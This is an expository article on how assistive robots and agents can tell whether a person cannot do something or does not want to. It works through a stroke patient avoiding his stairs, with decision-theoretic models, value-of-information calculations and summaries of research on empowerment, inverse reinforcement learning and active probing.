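# How an assistive agent can test whether a person cannot do something or does not want to

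## Why not doing something does not show whether a person can

An assistive agent is a robot or program that helps a particular person with everyday tasks, from carrying laundry to finishing a line of code. To be useful, it needs an idea of what that person can do and what they want, and it learns much of this by watching them. But there are often things a person never does, and watching alone cannot show whether they are unable to do them or do not want to. The agent can then use a probe, which is a change it makes in order to learn from the person's response. It might offer the option, make it easier, reward an attempt, or test the skill. Much of the evidence on how probes work comes from therapists, teachers and economists who have run them on other people, and far less comes from machines.

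A man who has had a stroke lives at home with a household robot. Before the stroke, he spent his afternoons in a workshop upstairs. In the three months since he left hospital, he has not climbed the stairs. The robot could carry his tools down to the kitchen, ask the family to fit a stair lift, coach him on the steps, or leave the matter alone. Which of these would help him depends on why he stays downstairs, and the robot cannot tell that from its log, which records only that he did not climb the stairs on any of the ninety days.

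### When a person tries

Four quantities are enough to describe his decision. His ability, p, is his actual chance of reaching the workshop if he tries with full effort and no help. His believed ability, p̂ (read "p-hat"), is the chance he thinks he has. The value v is what getting there is worth to him. The cost c covers everything an attempt takes out of him, from effort and pain to the fear of falling and the embarrassment of being found on the fourth step. He tries when

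p̂v > c

or, in words, when the value of the workshop, scaled down by his own estimate of success, is greater than the cost of the attempt. The units are arbitrary, since only the comparison counts.

Suppose c = 3. A man who longs for his workshop (v = 20) but thinks he has only a one in ten chance of managing the stairs (p̂ = 0.1) has p̂v = 2. A man who is fairly sure he can manage the stairs (p̂ = 0.9) but has lost most of his interest in woodwork (v = 2) has p̂v = 1.8. Both values are below c, so both men stay downstairs, but the first needs help or reassurance and the second may need nothing.

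Watching for longer does not reliably tell them apart, because the condition contains only the product of p̂ and v. That product is 2 for a man with p̂ = 0.1 and v = 20, and also for a man with p̂ = 0.8 and v = 2.5. The two men will act alike, even on days when the climb takes less effort. The model is rough, and it leaves out other reasons a man might stay downstairs, such as habit, low mood or not having thought of the workshop.

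His actual ability, p, does not appear in the condition. The state of his legs affects his decision only through what he believes about them, and that belief can be out of date. Perhaps he fell in his second week at home, when p was 0.1, and has since recovered to 0.8 without finding out. As long as he does not try, his belief stays wrong. He can also overestimate his ability. A man with p = 0.1 who believes it is 0.8 and values the workshop at 20 has p̂v = 16, so he sets off up the stairs and probably falls. The fact that someone does not try is therefore evidence about p only to the extent that p̂ tracks p.

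Here, a person "wants" an outcome if they would choose it when it took little effort. By that definition, the man with v = 2 wants his workshop a little, because he would go if the climb took only 1 unit of effort. He is unwilling to make the climb at its current level of effort, which differs from having no use for the workshop (v = 0). An observer would see him stay downstairs in both cases.

A person can be both unable and unwilling to do something, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence against the other. *A Logic of Inability* (2026), a formal study of what agents cannot do, illustrates the usual distinction with a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter and "not merely unwilling". But that person may never have meant to go in. Someone who has stayed downstairs for three months could therefore be able and willing to go upstairs, able but unwilling, willing but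 unable, or both unable and unwilling.

| | Wants the workshop (v = 20) | Does not want it (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Can climb (p = 0.9) | Stays down if he doubts himself (p̂ = 0.1) or if the attempt costs too much | Stays down |
| Cannot climb (p = 0.1) | Stays down if he knows it; tries and probably fails if he does not | Stays down |

If the man can climb the stairs and wants to, something else is stopping him, most likely fear or an outdated belief that he can't, and an expensive stair lift would only confirm it. The lift is meant for the man who wants to climb but cannot. If he does not want to climb (the right-hand column), the robot should mostly do nothing, whether or not he can. So even a robot that is certain he cannot climb still needs to find out whether he wants to before it decides whether to help.

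### Why an empowering agent needs the distinction

Some researchers want assistive agents to leave people's wishes out of the calculation altogether and to work on widening what people could do if they wished. The appeal is that wishes are hard to read and change over time. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give this idea a precise form. Their agent does not try to learn which goal a person holds. It considers a wide family of possible goals and asks of each one, g, how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Call that chance C_g. The person's individual power is then

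I = log₂ Σ C_g²

with the sum running over all the possible goals. The result is in bits, and a person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k of them. Heitzig and Potham derive the shape of the formula from a list of axioms, one of which requires that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. That forces an exponent above 1, and they argue that 2 is the natural choice. Its effect is easy to check: a person with an even chance at each of four goals scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as a person with a single certain goal.

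Suppose the man could reliably do four things: cook his supper, sit in the garden, visit his neighbour and work in his upstairs workshop. His power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot wrongly judges that he cannot reach the workshop, it computes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it gives him an even chance of climbing the stairs, it computes log₂ 3.25, or about 1.70 bits.

The missing 0.42 of a bit makes the robot overvalue some changes and overlook the harm in others. It calculates that a stair lift would raise his power from 1.58 bits to 2, although the lift would add nothing to what he can reach. It also calculates no loss from storing boxes on the stairs, because a goal it thinks he cannot reach adds nothing to the sum. It would therefore let him be shut out of a room he could have walked to.

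Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of several people so that those with the least power get the most weight. With their inequality parameter set to 1, the weight on a person's next bit of power is proportional to 2^−I, where I is the person's current power in bits. This is 1/4 for a man at 2 bits and 1/3 for a man at 1.58 bits. In a shared household, underrating a man's power as 1.58 bits when it is 2 therefore also gives his supposed needs a third more weight relative to everyone else's, and steers the robot towards help he can do without.

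This measure is meant to ignore what the man wants. A follow-up paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), describes the underlying question as counterfactual: how capable would the person be of reaching the goal if they were pursuing it? A man who has lost interest in woodwork therefore keeps his full 2 bits. But if the robot estimates C_g from his behaviour, the estimate depends on what he wanted. If he spent ninety days downstairs, he may have tried to reach the workshop and failed, or he may have wanted something else. Only the first explanation lowers C_g, so the robot has to work out what he wanted before it can interpret the log, even though it is designed to ignore preferences.

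Heitzig and Potham do not claim to solve this problem. They assume a model of how a person behaves when holding each goal, and compute the score from it. They also warn that a faulty training process could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and so lead to "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly say that their theorems apply to the actual person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. The behaviour model also determines how Heitzig and Potham's measure handles a gap between p and p̂. If the model includes the man's habit of not trying because he expects to fall, his C_g for the workshop will be near zero even if p is 0.8. It is defensible to say he lacks power here, since he will not get to the workshop. But a robot that confused C_g with p would order the lift, when the right remedy is to correct his belief.

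Agents of this general type already exist. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant on a related objective that scores how much influence a person's next actions have. Without inferring the programmer's goal, the assistant fills in code that a language model can predict and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. Its training signal came from programs people had already written, which are again a record of what people did.

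### Needless takeover and abandonment

An agent that misreads why a person has not done something can make two mistakes. One is needless takeover, where it acts for someone who could have managed or who did not want the thing done. The other is abandonment, where it assumes the person chose not to act and fails to give help they needed.

In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a simulated household around this pair of errors, which they illustrate with a person making coffee. One robot stands idle until she fails. Another works out what she wants and does the whole job, which leaves her dissatisfied. The robot they aim for helps with the one step she cannot manage. These scenes set out a design goal, not findings from users, and Cao and colleagues turned them into a scoring system. Their robot earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals and loses 20 if a task is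 unfinished at the end. In the last phase of training, it also loses 30 points for completing a goal she could have completed herself, so needless help scores −10, which is worse than standing still for a moment.

Those figures are the designers' judgement, and another designer could pick others. In the workshop case, the stakes depend heavily on which cell of the table the man is in. If he cannot climb and longs to, abandoning him may deprive him for years of something he values at 20. If he has no interest in the tools, carrying them down leaves some clutter in his kitchen. If he can climb and would with a little encouragement, carrying them down takes away his reason to practise, and p may fall.

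Both errors also tend to go unnoticed, because the man's behaviour seems to confirm them. If the robot brings the tools down every morning, he has less reason to go up, so he stays downstairs. If the robot decides that he has lost interest, he still stays downstairs, as it predicted. Rehabilitation researchers use the term "nonuse" for the gap between what a patient can do when asked and what he does unprompted. A log of unprompted behaviour, however long, cannot reveal that gap.

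### What an agent can learn by watching

Programs that infer what people want from what they do generally need a list of what those people could have done instead. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) call this list the choice set and study what happens when the agent has it wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also stocks a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts, but she didn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

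The robot reaches that conclusion by a standard method. It assumes that a person picks each available option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they choose the better option, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice. For the man on the ground floor, suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that an afternoon upstairs is worth 1 more to him than an afternoon downstairs, or that it is worth 1 less. Suppose also that β is 1 and that each day is a separate choice. If the robot assumes that he can climb, a day downstairs has probability 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second. The odds that he dislikes the workshop then grow by a factor of about 2.7 a day and reach 148 to 1 after five days. If the robot assumes that he cannot climb, a day downstairs has probability 1 under both hypotheses,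 so the odds stay at 1 to 1. What the robot concludes from the same five days therefore depends on what it assumed about his ability before it observed him.

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm done when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a 20-by-20 grid containing lava, and the robot inferred the person's reward from that route and then planned its own. Regret was the reward lost compared with using the correct list of options. They sorted the mismatches into five classes, according to how the robot's list overlapped with the person's and whether the person had access to the best option. The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often did no harm. When the best option was on both lists and one list contained the other, mean regret was 0.04 if the robot's list was too short and −0.04 if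 it was too long. These errors cancel in expectation, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must whenever the person would have made the same choice from either list.

The bad results came when the robot's list of options included one that was better than anything the person could actually do. Mean regret was 0.228 when the list also included everything the person could do. When it left out some of the person's options, mean regret rose to 2.059, and in one run it reached almost 25. In the clearest failure, the simulated person had only poor routes to choose from and took the least bad. That route was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth.

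They suggest erring on the side of a long list, which means assuming that people have more options than they may have. This is less safe than it sounds in the stairs example. A longer list assumes that the man can climb, and under that assumption the robot concluded from five days downstairs, at odds of 148 to 1, that he was showing dislike. Their own analysis explains why. A list that includes all of the person's real options guards against a complete reversal only if the person has at least two of them, because the list must then contain something worse than what they chose. A man who cannot climb has only one option regarding the workshop, which is to stay downstairs, and the robot counts this as a preference every day.

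The opposite assumption is easier to correct in one respect. If the robot assumes that he cannot climb and then sees him at the top of the stairs, it has observed something it treated as impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default behaviour. But if he can climb and does not want to, the robot will never make the observation that would reveal its mistake.

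Watching works much better when people try and fail, as they do in Cao and colleagues' simulated homes. Their robot summarises a person's ability in six numbers between 0 and 1: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. It estimates these from a short window of recent behaviour, after training on examples labelled with the true values. In unfamiliar kitchens, a helper that used the capability estimate completed 0.419 of the tasks, against 0.374 for the same helper without it. The gain is modest, and the helper without the estimate did better on a score that also rewards short routes (0.235 against 0.176). The penalty for needless help had a clearer effect on the quality of the assistance, raising the index of how much of the help was necessary from 0.455 to 0.498, while task success barely changed (0.488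 to 0.483).

Each simulated person in these homes receives a task and a set of disabilities, and always tries, because a planning program sends them after every goal in turn. When one of them stands at the microwave and the door stays shut, the cause must be inability, because the simulation does not include unwillingness. Cao and colleagues also excluded from the test any combination of task and disabilities that would have let the person finish the whole task alone. Their results therefore bear on how well a robot can locate the failing step when someone is visibly struggling with it, whereas the man downstairs has made no failed attempt that a robot could learn from.

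A later paper, *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), states the ambiguity more openly. It studies pairs of simulated robots that carry a beam or a rod together, where one robot has a hidden fault such as a stiff joint. The paper points out that a demonstration shows what the faulty robot did, not what it could have done, so a movement it never makes may be impossible for it or just unnecessary. The researchers therefore also watch the other robot, because the way it compensates for its partner's weakness is evidence of what that weakness is. Across their three settings, this substantially improved both the estimate of the fault and the performance on a new task with obstacles. The idea applies to a household up to a point. If the man's wife has begun to bring small repairs down from the workshop for him, that is evidence that he cannot fetch them, and also some evidence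 that he still wants them. But Ye and colleagues assume that both robots are pursuing a known goal and choosing their actions by a known rule because, they say, nobody can infer physical capability from arbitrary behaviour.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, come closest to the workshop problem. They begin with a household robot whose human partner keeps avoiding part of the home, either as a deliberate strategy or because the partner cannot do what is needed there. Their program generates possible sets of capabilities, simulates what a person with each set would do, and keeps the sets that produce behaviour similar to the partner's. With simulated partners in a tidying task, it recovered 20 yes-or-no capabilities almost perfectly after five rounds. A competing method that counted a skill as present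 only after the partner used it, in effect treating every omission as inability, learned more slowly.

The program had more difficulty inferring the capabilities of real people. Fifteen participants played a cooking game under imposed restrictions, such as not handling tomatoes, and produced 225 recorded games. The original program allowed for only one best course of action for each set of capabilities. People kept doing something else, so the program often could not update its estimate. A revised version allowed for many reasonable courses of action. For the three types of restriction, it cut the mismatch between inferred and true capabilities from 0.49 to about 0.29, from 0.75 to about 0.39, and from 0.46 to about 0.27. This is a large improvement, but many errors remained even though the game involved only ten capabilities and a known objective.

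Tisnikar and colleagues' method relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the program already knows the partner's preferences, which are part of a known reward, so it never has to determine whether an omission was a choice. The second is that the partner knows their own capabilities exactly, so p̂ equals p in the terms used here. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modelling capabilities and preferences together in future work, so as of July 2026 a group working directly on the problem still treated it as open.

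A joint model would still need data from situations where ability and preference lead to different behavior, and everyday life provides such data only by chance. Suppose the man's grandson has a birthday coming and a wooden train that needs mending, which adds 5 to the value of an hour upstairs. For a man with p̂ = 0.1 and v = 20, p̂v rises from 2 to 2.5, still less than the cost of 3, so he doesn't go up. For a man with p̂ = 0.8 and v = 2.5, it rises from 2 to 6, so he does. That afternoon's behavior distinguishes the two men, which ninety days of watching could not do. To tell them apart without waiting for such an event, a robot has to choose an experiment that has the same effect.

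## Choosing a probe by what its answer would change

The robot in the stairs case could try several probes, each of which would place some burden on the man. It could offer him an afternoon in the workshop. It could carry him up in a chair and bring him back whenever he liked, so that the state of his legs would not matter. Or it could ask him to climb a few steps while it steadied him. To choose using decision theory, the robot lists the possible explanations, estimates how a man in each situation would respond to each probe, and works out what it would do after each response. A probe is worth running only if the expected improvement in the robot's decision outweighs the burden on the man.

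### Updating on a response

The explanations are the four combinations of ability and wanting, with ability simplified to yes or no. For each explanation, the table gives a prior probability (the robot's estimate before it probes) and the chance of each response. The numbers are illustrative. A real robot would have to estimate them from similar patients and from what it knew about this one.

| | Prior | Declines a bare offer | Accepts an assisted trip | Passes a skill test |
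|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can and wants | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Can and does not want | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Cannot and wants | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Cannot and does not want | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Before any probe, there is a 50% chance that he can climb and a 40% chance that he wants his workshop. Even if he can climb and wants to go up, he declines the bare offer 70% of the time, because he doubts himself or dreads the climb.

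When the robot sees a response, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each prior by the chance of that response in that case, then dividing by the total. If the man declines the bare offer, the four products are 0.105, 0.3325, 0.2 and 0.25, which add up to 0.8875. Dividing by this moves "can" from 0.50 to 0.49 and "wants" from 0.40 to 0.34. The robot learns almost nothing about whether he can, because able men decline 87.5% of the time and unable men 90%.

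Offering an assisted trip is more revealing, because someone who wants to go is more likely to accept when the effort is removed. If he accepts, the probability of "wants" rises to 0.84, and if he refuses, it falls to 0.13. Accepting the bare offer would also have raised it to 0.84, but the robot would expect that answer only 11% of the time, against 38% for the assisted trip.

The skill test bears on ability. A pass raises "can" from 0.50 to 0.95 and a failure lowers it to 0.10.

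### What the answer is worth

These shifts in probability do not yet tell the robot which probe to run. For that it needs the value of information, which is how much better its later decision is expected to be because it probed first. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when software agents should ask and when they should act, traces the concept to the decision theorists Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and defines it in essentially this form:

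value of a probe = (expected payoff of the best action after the response) − (payoff of the best action now)

The agent then subtracts the burden of asking from each question's value, and stops asking when no question has a positive net value. The idea also has a long history in interface design. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for systems that share control with their users, which include using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the burden of that dialogue.

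The robot can choose a practice programme on the stairs, choose a stair lift, or leave the man alone. The programme is worth 10 if he can climb and wants to, and the lift is worth 10 if he cannot climb but wants to. In any other case, either one is worth −4, because it wastes his time or fills his hallway with unneeded equipment. Leaving him alone is worth 0. If x is the chance that an intervention is the right one, its expected value is 10x − 4(1 − x), which is positive only when x is above 0.286. With the priors in the table, the expected value is −1.9 for the programme and −0.5 for the lift, so a robot that had to decide now would leave him alone.

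If he accepts the assisted trip, the probability that he wants the workshop and cannot climb rises to 0.53, and the lift then has an expected value of 3.37. If he refuses, the robot leaves him alone. Since he accepts with probability 0.38, the expected value of the trip is 0.38 × 3.37, or 1.28.

The skill test alone is worth almost as much. If he fails, as he does 52.5% of the time, the lift has a 0.45 chance of being right and an average value of 2.33, so the test is worth 1.23. If he passes, he can almost certainly climb, but the robot still leaves him alone because the chance that he both can and wants to is only 0.284, just under the threshold.

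Running the two probes in sequence is worth 2.65, more than the sum of their separate values. The robot offers the trip first and tests his climbing only if he accepts. The practice programme has a 0.72 chance of being right if he passes, and the lift has a 0.83 chance if he fails. With perfect knowledge of his case, the robot's expected value would be 4.0, so the two fallible probes recover about two-thirds of the possible gain.

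If he refuses the trip, the test is worth nothing. A failure would then raise the chance that he needs a lift only to 0.16, and a pass would raise the chance that he needs practice only to 0.08. Both are below 0.286, so the robot would leave him alone whatever the result, even though the test would greatly change its belief about his legs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes each action's expected payoff as a straight line when plotted against a probability, with the best available payoff following whichever line is highest. A response has value only if it can change which action's line is highest at the robot's updated belief.

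The order of the probes matters once we count the burden they put on him. If we subtract 0.5 for the effort and embarrassment of the trip and 1 for the test, offering the trip first has a higher net value (1.77) than testing first (1.15), because he then takes the test only if he accepts the trip.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the usual shortcut of valuing a question as if the agent will act as soon as it has the answer. This keeps the calculation small, but when probes burden the person, the agent can reject ones that are worthwhile only in combination. If the trip and the test each impose a burden of 1.3 on the man, neither is worth running alone, so a robot that looks only one step ahead would run neither. But running the trip, and then the test if he accepts, is worth 0.86 after subtracting the burden.

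The same paper assigns information value to actions that a user might correct. For example, the robot could carry one box of tools down to the kitchen and see whether he objects. A stair lift is a poor trial of this kind because it would already be installed by the time he complained.

### Learning things that do not help

Many probing systems choose the action that most reduces uncertainty, regardless of how the information will be used. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ P log₂ P over the possible cases, which is 1.94 bits for the four priors in the stairs example. Ranking probes by this measure gives a different order from ranking them by what their answers would change.

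| Probe | Expected reduction in uncertainty (bits) | Value to the decision, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare offer | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Assisted trip | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| Skill test | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| Assisted trip, then test if he accepts | 0.62 | 2.65 |

The test alone and the two-step sequence supply the same amount of information, to two decimal places, but the sequence is worth more than twice as much. A robot that chose probes only by the information they supply would also run the test after a refused trip, because the test would still remove 0.61 bits of uncertainty. *From Answers to Policies* (2026), which studies how an AI system might investigate a fault as an expert would, similarly notes that an observation can rule out explanations without changing which repair is justified. It recommends recording in advance which observation would alter the next action. After a refusal, the household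 robot could see from that record that no test result could change its plan.

An agent that values options whether or not the person wants them has a reason to run the skill test anyway. Heitzig and Potham's agent, which scores how many different goals a person could attain, is one example. A crude version of its payoffs gives the lift 10 whenever the man cannot climb and −4 whenever he can, regardless of his interest in woodwork. This version omits the practice programme, since a man who can climb already has the option. The agent would fit the lift after either response to the assisted trip, so the trip is worth nothing to it. The skill test is worth 1.55 at the start and 1.78 after he has refused the trip.

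His refusal therefore gives the agent more reason to test him. Under these priors, men who can climb are less likely to want the workshop and so refuse slightly more often, which means his refusal raises the probability that he can climb from 0.50 to 0.56. This brings the agent closer to the point where it would do without the lift, so the test is more likely to change its decision.

The man may take up woodwork again in the spring, which is a reason to test him now, because a robot that knows he can climb will keep the stairs clear for him. But the robot could also keep the stairs clear without testing him, and run the test in the spring if the question came up. Testing him now demands effort for the sake of a wish he may never have. An option-valuing agent could account for that effort by subtracting a penalty from the test's value, and in this example any penalty above 1.78 would stop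 it from testing him. The penalty has to be separate from its measure of his options, because an uncomfortable half-hour on the stairs removes none of them.

The ranking of the single probes is sensitive to how many men with no interest in the workshop accept the trip anyway, perhaps out of politeness to the robot or boredom. The table assumes 10%, and each further 10 percentage points lowers the trip's value by 0.24. The trip and the test are worth the same at about 12%, and at 30% the trip is worth 0.80 and the test 1.23. Even at 30%, the two-step sequence is worth 2.17, more than either probe alone, and the test is still useless after a refusal.

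That last result depends on how often men who want the workshop turn the trip down. If embarrassment at being carried led half of them to refuse, instead of a fifth, a refusal would be weaker evidence and the test would be worth 0.24. So a robot needs a reasonable estimate of how many people who want to go would still refuse before it treats a refusal as conclusive.

### Choosing the environment

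The assisted trip changes the man's surroundings to see whether his behaviour changes. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent finds rewarding from what it does, has a theory of such experiments. A known difficulty is that behaviour in a single environment is generally consistent with infinitely many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016) separate the causes of this ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

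Part of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves behaviour the same in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. Experiments also cannot rule out that an agent finds everything equally rewarding, since such an agent could behave in any way. Experimental unidentifiability, their term for rewards that produce the same behaviour in the current environment but would lead to different behaviour in another, matters more.

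Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is mildly rewarding too, and the agent picks a shortest path through y whenever there is one. Both explanations fit what the agent does in that maze, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives a rough idea of how much value y has.

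Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could set up any environment at all would need surprisingly few. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter finds the most and least rewarding states by knockout. Each experiment pairs off the remaining candidates and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other, which halves the field.
2. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where that state lies between the two extremes. A binary search does this for all the states at once.

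The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate. For 16 states and an error of 0.01, about 15 experiments are enough (four to find the best state, four to find the worst and seven for the search). The experiments rank all the states and measure the distances between them on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, which is the most that any observation of behaviour could reveal.

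A household robot cannot rearrange a person's life so freely. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited set of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment that would rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions even if the agent responded in the least informative way. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 maze with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and measured the largest error in any square's estimated value. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.97 for the best method that picked mazes at random, which is nearly enough to mistake a square worth 1 for one worth nothing, and 0.27 for their algorithm.

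Both results depend on assumptions that don't hold in the stairs case. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, and the experimenter must know how each environment works, including what would happen if the agent tried each action. For a man and a staircase, the experimenter would have to know p. An experimenter who was wrong about p would repeat the mistake in every environment that still contained the stairs.

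The assisted trip avoids this problem by creating an environment whose workings the robot knows. Its own chair will reach the landing, whatever the state of the man's legs. He has to believe this too, because if he expects the robot to drop him, he will refuse whether or not he wants to do woodwork. This is another reason to offer the trip before the test. When the robot doesn't know what a person can do, it can most safely learn about their preferences where ability makes no difference.

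When that is impossible, the robot has to guess whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate what the person can do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, note that assistive robots usually assume every user can demonstrate anything, and so treat a disabled user's clumsy movements as intended. They propose that robots underestimate the person's abilities by comparing a demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives. They prove that this has a better worst case than overestimating. Freedman and colleagues advised the opposite, but underestimating looks safer for someone who never tries, because the robot stays ignorant instead of being misled.

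Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by a criterion closer to the value of information. Their learner looks for the environment where its current best plan would fall furthest short of what it could achieve if it knew the true rewards, and asks a human expert to demonstrate the task there. They prefer this to reducing entropy because some uncertainty concerns states that no sensible plan would visit, and resolving it wastes the expert's time. In their example, a maze has three goal squares and the expert walks to the nearest. Repeating that maze would show the same goal each time, while demonstrations in three mazes chosen by their method revealed all three goals and most of the dangerous squares. The criterion also tends to avoid tasks that are impossible for the expert, because when every plan fails,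 the learner's plan falls little short of the best one. *CRED* (2026) applies environment design to robots that learn by asking people to compare two routes, but returns to choosing the surroundings that make each comparison most informative.

### Robots that act in order to find out

Robots can also run experiments through their own movements. Much of this work goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016). *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* describes a self-driving car that tests whether a nearby driver is paying attention by edging into her lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid the car, while a distracted one carries on. The car predicts how each kind of driver would respond to a manoeuvre, using a model learned from recorded driving. In the model, distracted drivers give less weight to avoiding collisions. The car scores each plan by the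 expected fall in entropy, meaning its uncertainty about whether the driver is attentive, plus a multiple of its ordinary driving objective, which keeps it from causing a crash to get the information.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against this car in a simulator, watching the road in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. The car probed them by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them, or inching into a junction. Across these three situations, it put more probability on the driver's true state than a car that only observed, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. When the driver seemed distracted, the car braked less sharply or backed out of the junction. The sample was small and the car had only two states to tell apart, but the drivers were real people, and the researchers knew their true state because they had assigned it.

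Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a person's state is not an end in itself and that balancing it against the robot's other goals remains difficult. Their score rewards any reduction in entropy, so in the stairs example, used alone, it would favour the skill test over the assisted trip, and would still favour the test after a refusal. It also has no penalty for annoying the driver. They had not tested whether people accept being probed, and they note that a probe might change the state it is meant to measure.

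Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to groups in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*. Their robot moves among a crowd to provoke reactions and infers each person's personality from how they walk around it. In simulation, probing reduced the error in those estimates by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation. The two measures are on different scales, but the gap suggests that a robot can become much more confident without becoming much more accurate. Because probing can make people uncomfortable, Ji and colleagues tuned the robot to behave less aggressively.

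In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) make probing less wasteful by having the robot do useful work at the same time. The robot looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, it compares the next actions people would take under each pair of possible goals and adds up the differences. It then plans a few moves ahead, looking for actions that both help with the task and bring the person to such a point.

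A person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes in a kitchen, and only the person knows which one. Suppose the robot has narrowed it down to a parfait or oatmeal. Both need a spoon, so the robot fetches the spoon and leaves the person to fetch either sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal. This works because, as an earlier paper from the same group, *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), explains, actions that serve nearly every remaining goal, or none of them, reveal little, while actions that serve only a few narrow the possibilities. Since nobody repeats a step, a robot that takes the shared steps leaves the revealing ones to the person.

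With simulated cooks, whose recipes took 18.7 steps on average, the method added 0.70 unnecessary steps. A version of Sadigh and colleagues' information-seeking approach, adapted to the kitchen, added 7.02. A version of the new method that ignored what had already happened added 9.46, and a method that inferred the person's goal without trying to elicit it added 11.0. Ghose and colleagues say the information-seeking robot failed because it chose whichever action would shift its beliefs most, even when that action didn't help make the meal. For example, in one trial on a physical robot, it fetched an onion for a smoothie.

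The physical trials are much weaker evidence than the simulation. There were only two, and one of the researchers acted as the cook. The new method took one unnecessary step in the first trial and three in the second, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. Ghose and colleagues also tried the approach in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker drives a hider towards places where different escape plans diverge. The robot caught the hider sooner than it did with two simpler strategies in all four simulated settings, and again in a real room where a researcher steered the hider.

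In the stairs case, an assisted trip is a critical decision point for finding out whether the man wants to go to the workshop, since men who want to go accept it eight times as often as men who do not. But Ghose and colleagues' kitchen task excludes the possibilities that make the man's behavior hard to interpret. They assume that the person can perform every step, acts rationally, makes no mistakes and keeps the same goal throughout. Neither partner can wait, so every turn produces an action for the robot to interpret. To use their planner, the household robot would have to treat doing nothing as a possible move, add a goal that staying downstairs satisfies, and keep separate predictions for a man who can climb and a man who cannot.

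## Offering the option and asking about it

In the stairs example, the bare offer told the robot little because most men decline it whether or not their legs can manage the stairs. But it demands less of the man than any other probe, and the robot can learn more from it by paying attention to what the offer changes. An offer can make an option available, as when the robot clears the boxes off the stairs and heats the workshop. It can remind the man of an option he already had. It can also tell him that he is allowed to go, which matters if the hospital told him to keep off the stairs and nobody has said otherwise since.

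If he accepts, the offer probably supplied something that had been missing. But suppose the robot heats the room, mentions it to him and passes on his physiotherapist's permission, all on the same afternoon. If he then goes up, that shows he can climb the stairs and wants to, but not what had kept him downstairs. Making the changes a few days apart would show which one mattered. The delay is worthwhile if the answer affects what the robot does later. For example, he will need occasional reminders if he is forgetful, but not if he was only waiting for permission.

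Asking "Shall I mend the train for you?" is a different test from saying "The workshop is warm if you want it", because accepting the offer would spare him both the climb and the woodwork.

| His response | When the robot offers the option | When the robot offers to do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | He probably wants to go and thinks he can get there | He wants the train mended, which says little about his legs or his interest in woodwork |
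| Refuses | He may doubt himself, dread the climb or not want to go | He may not care about the train, or may want to mend it himself |
| Says nothing | He may not have heard, or may still be thinking | The same, so the robot should not go ahead |

A man who can climb may still let the robot mend the train because it saves him trouble. If the robot took this as a sign that he can't climb, it would gradually start doing things for him that he could do himself.

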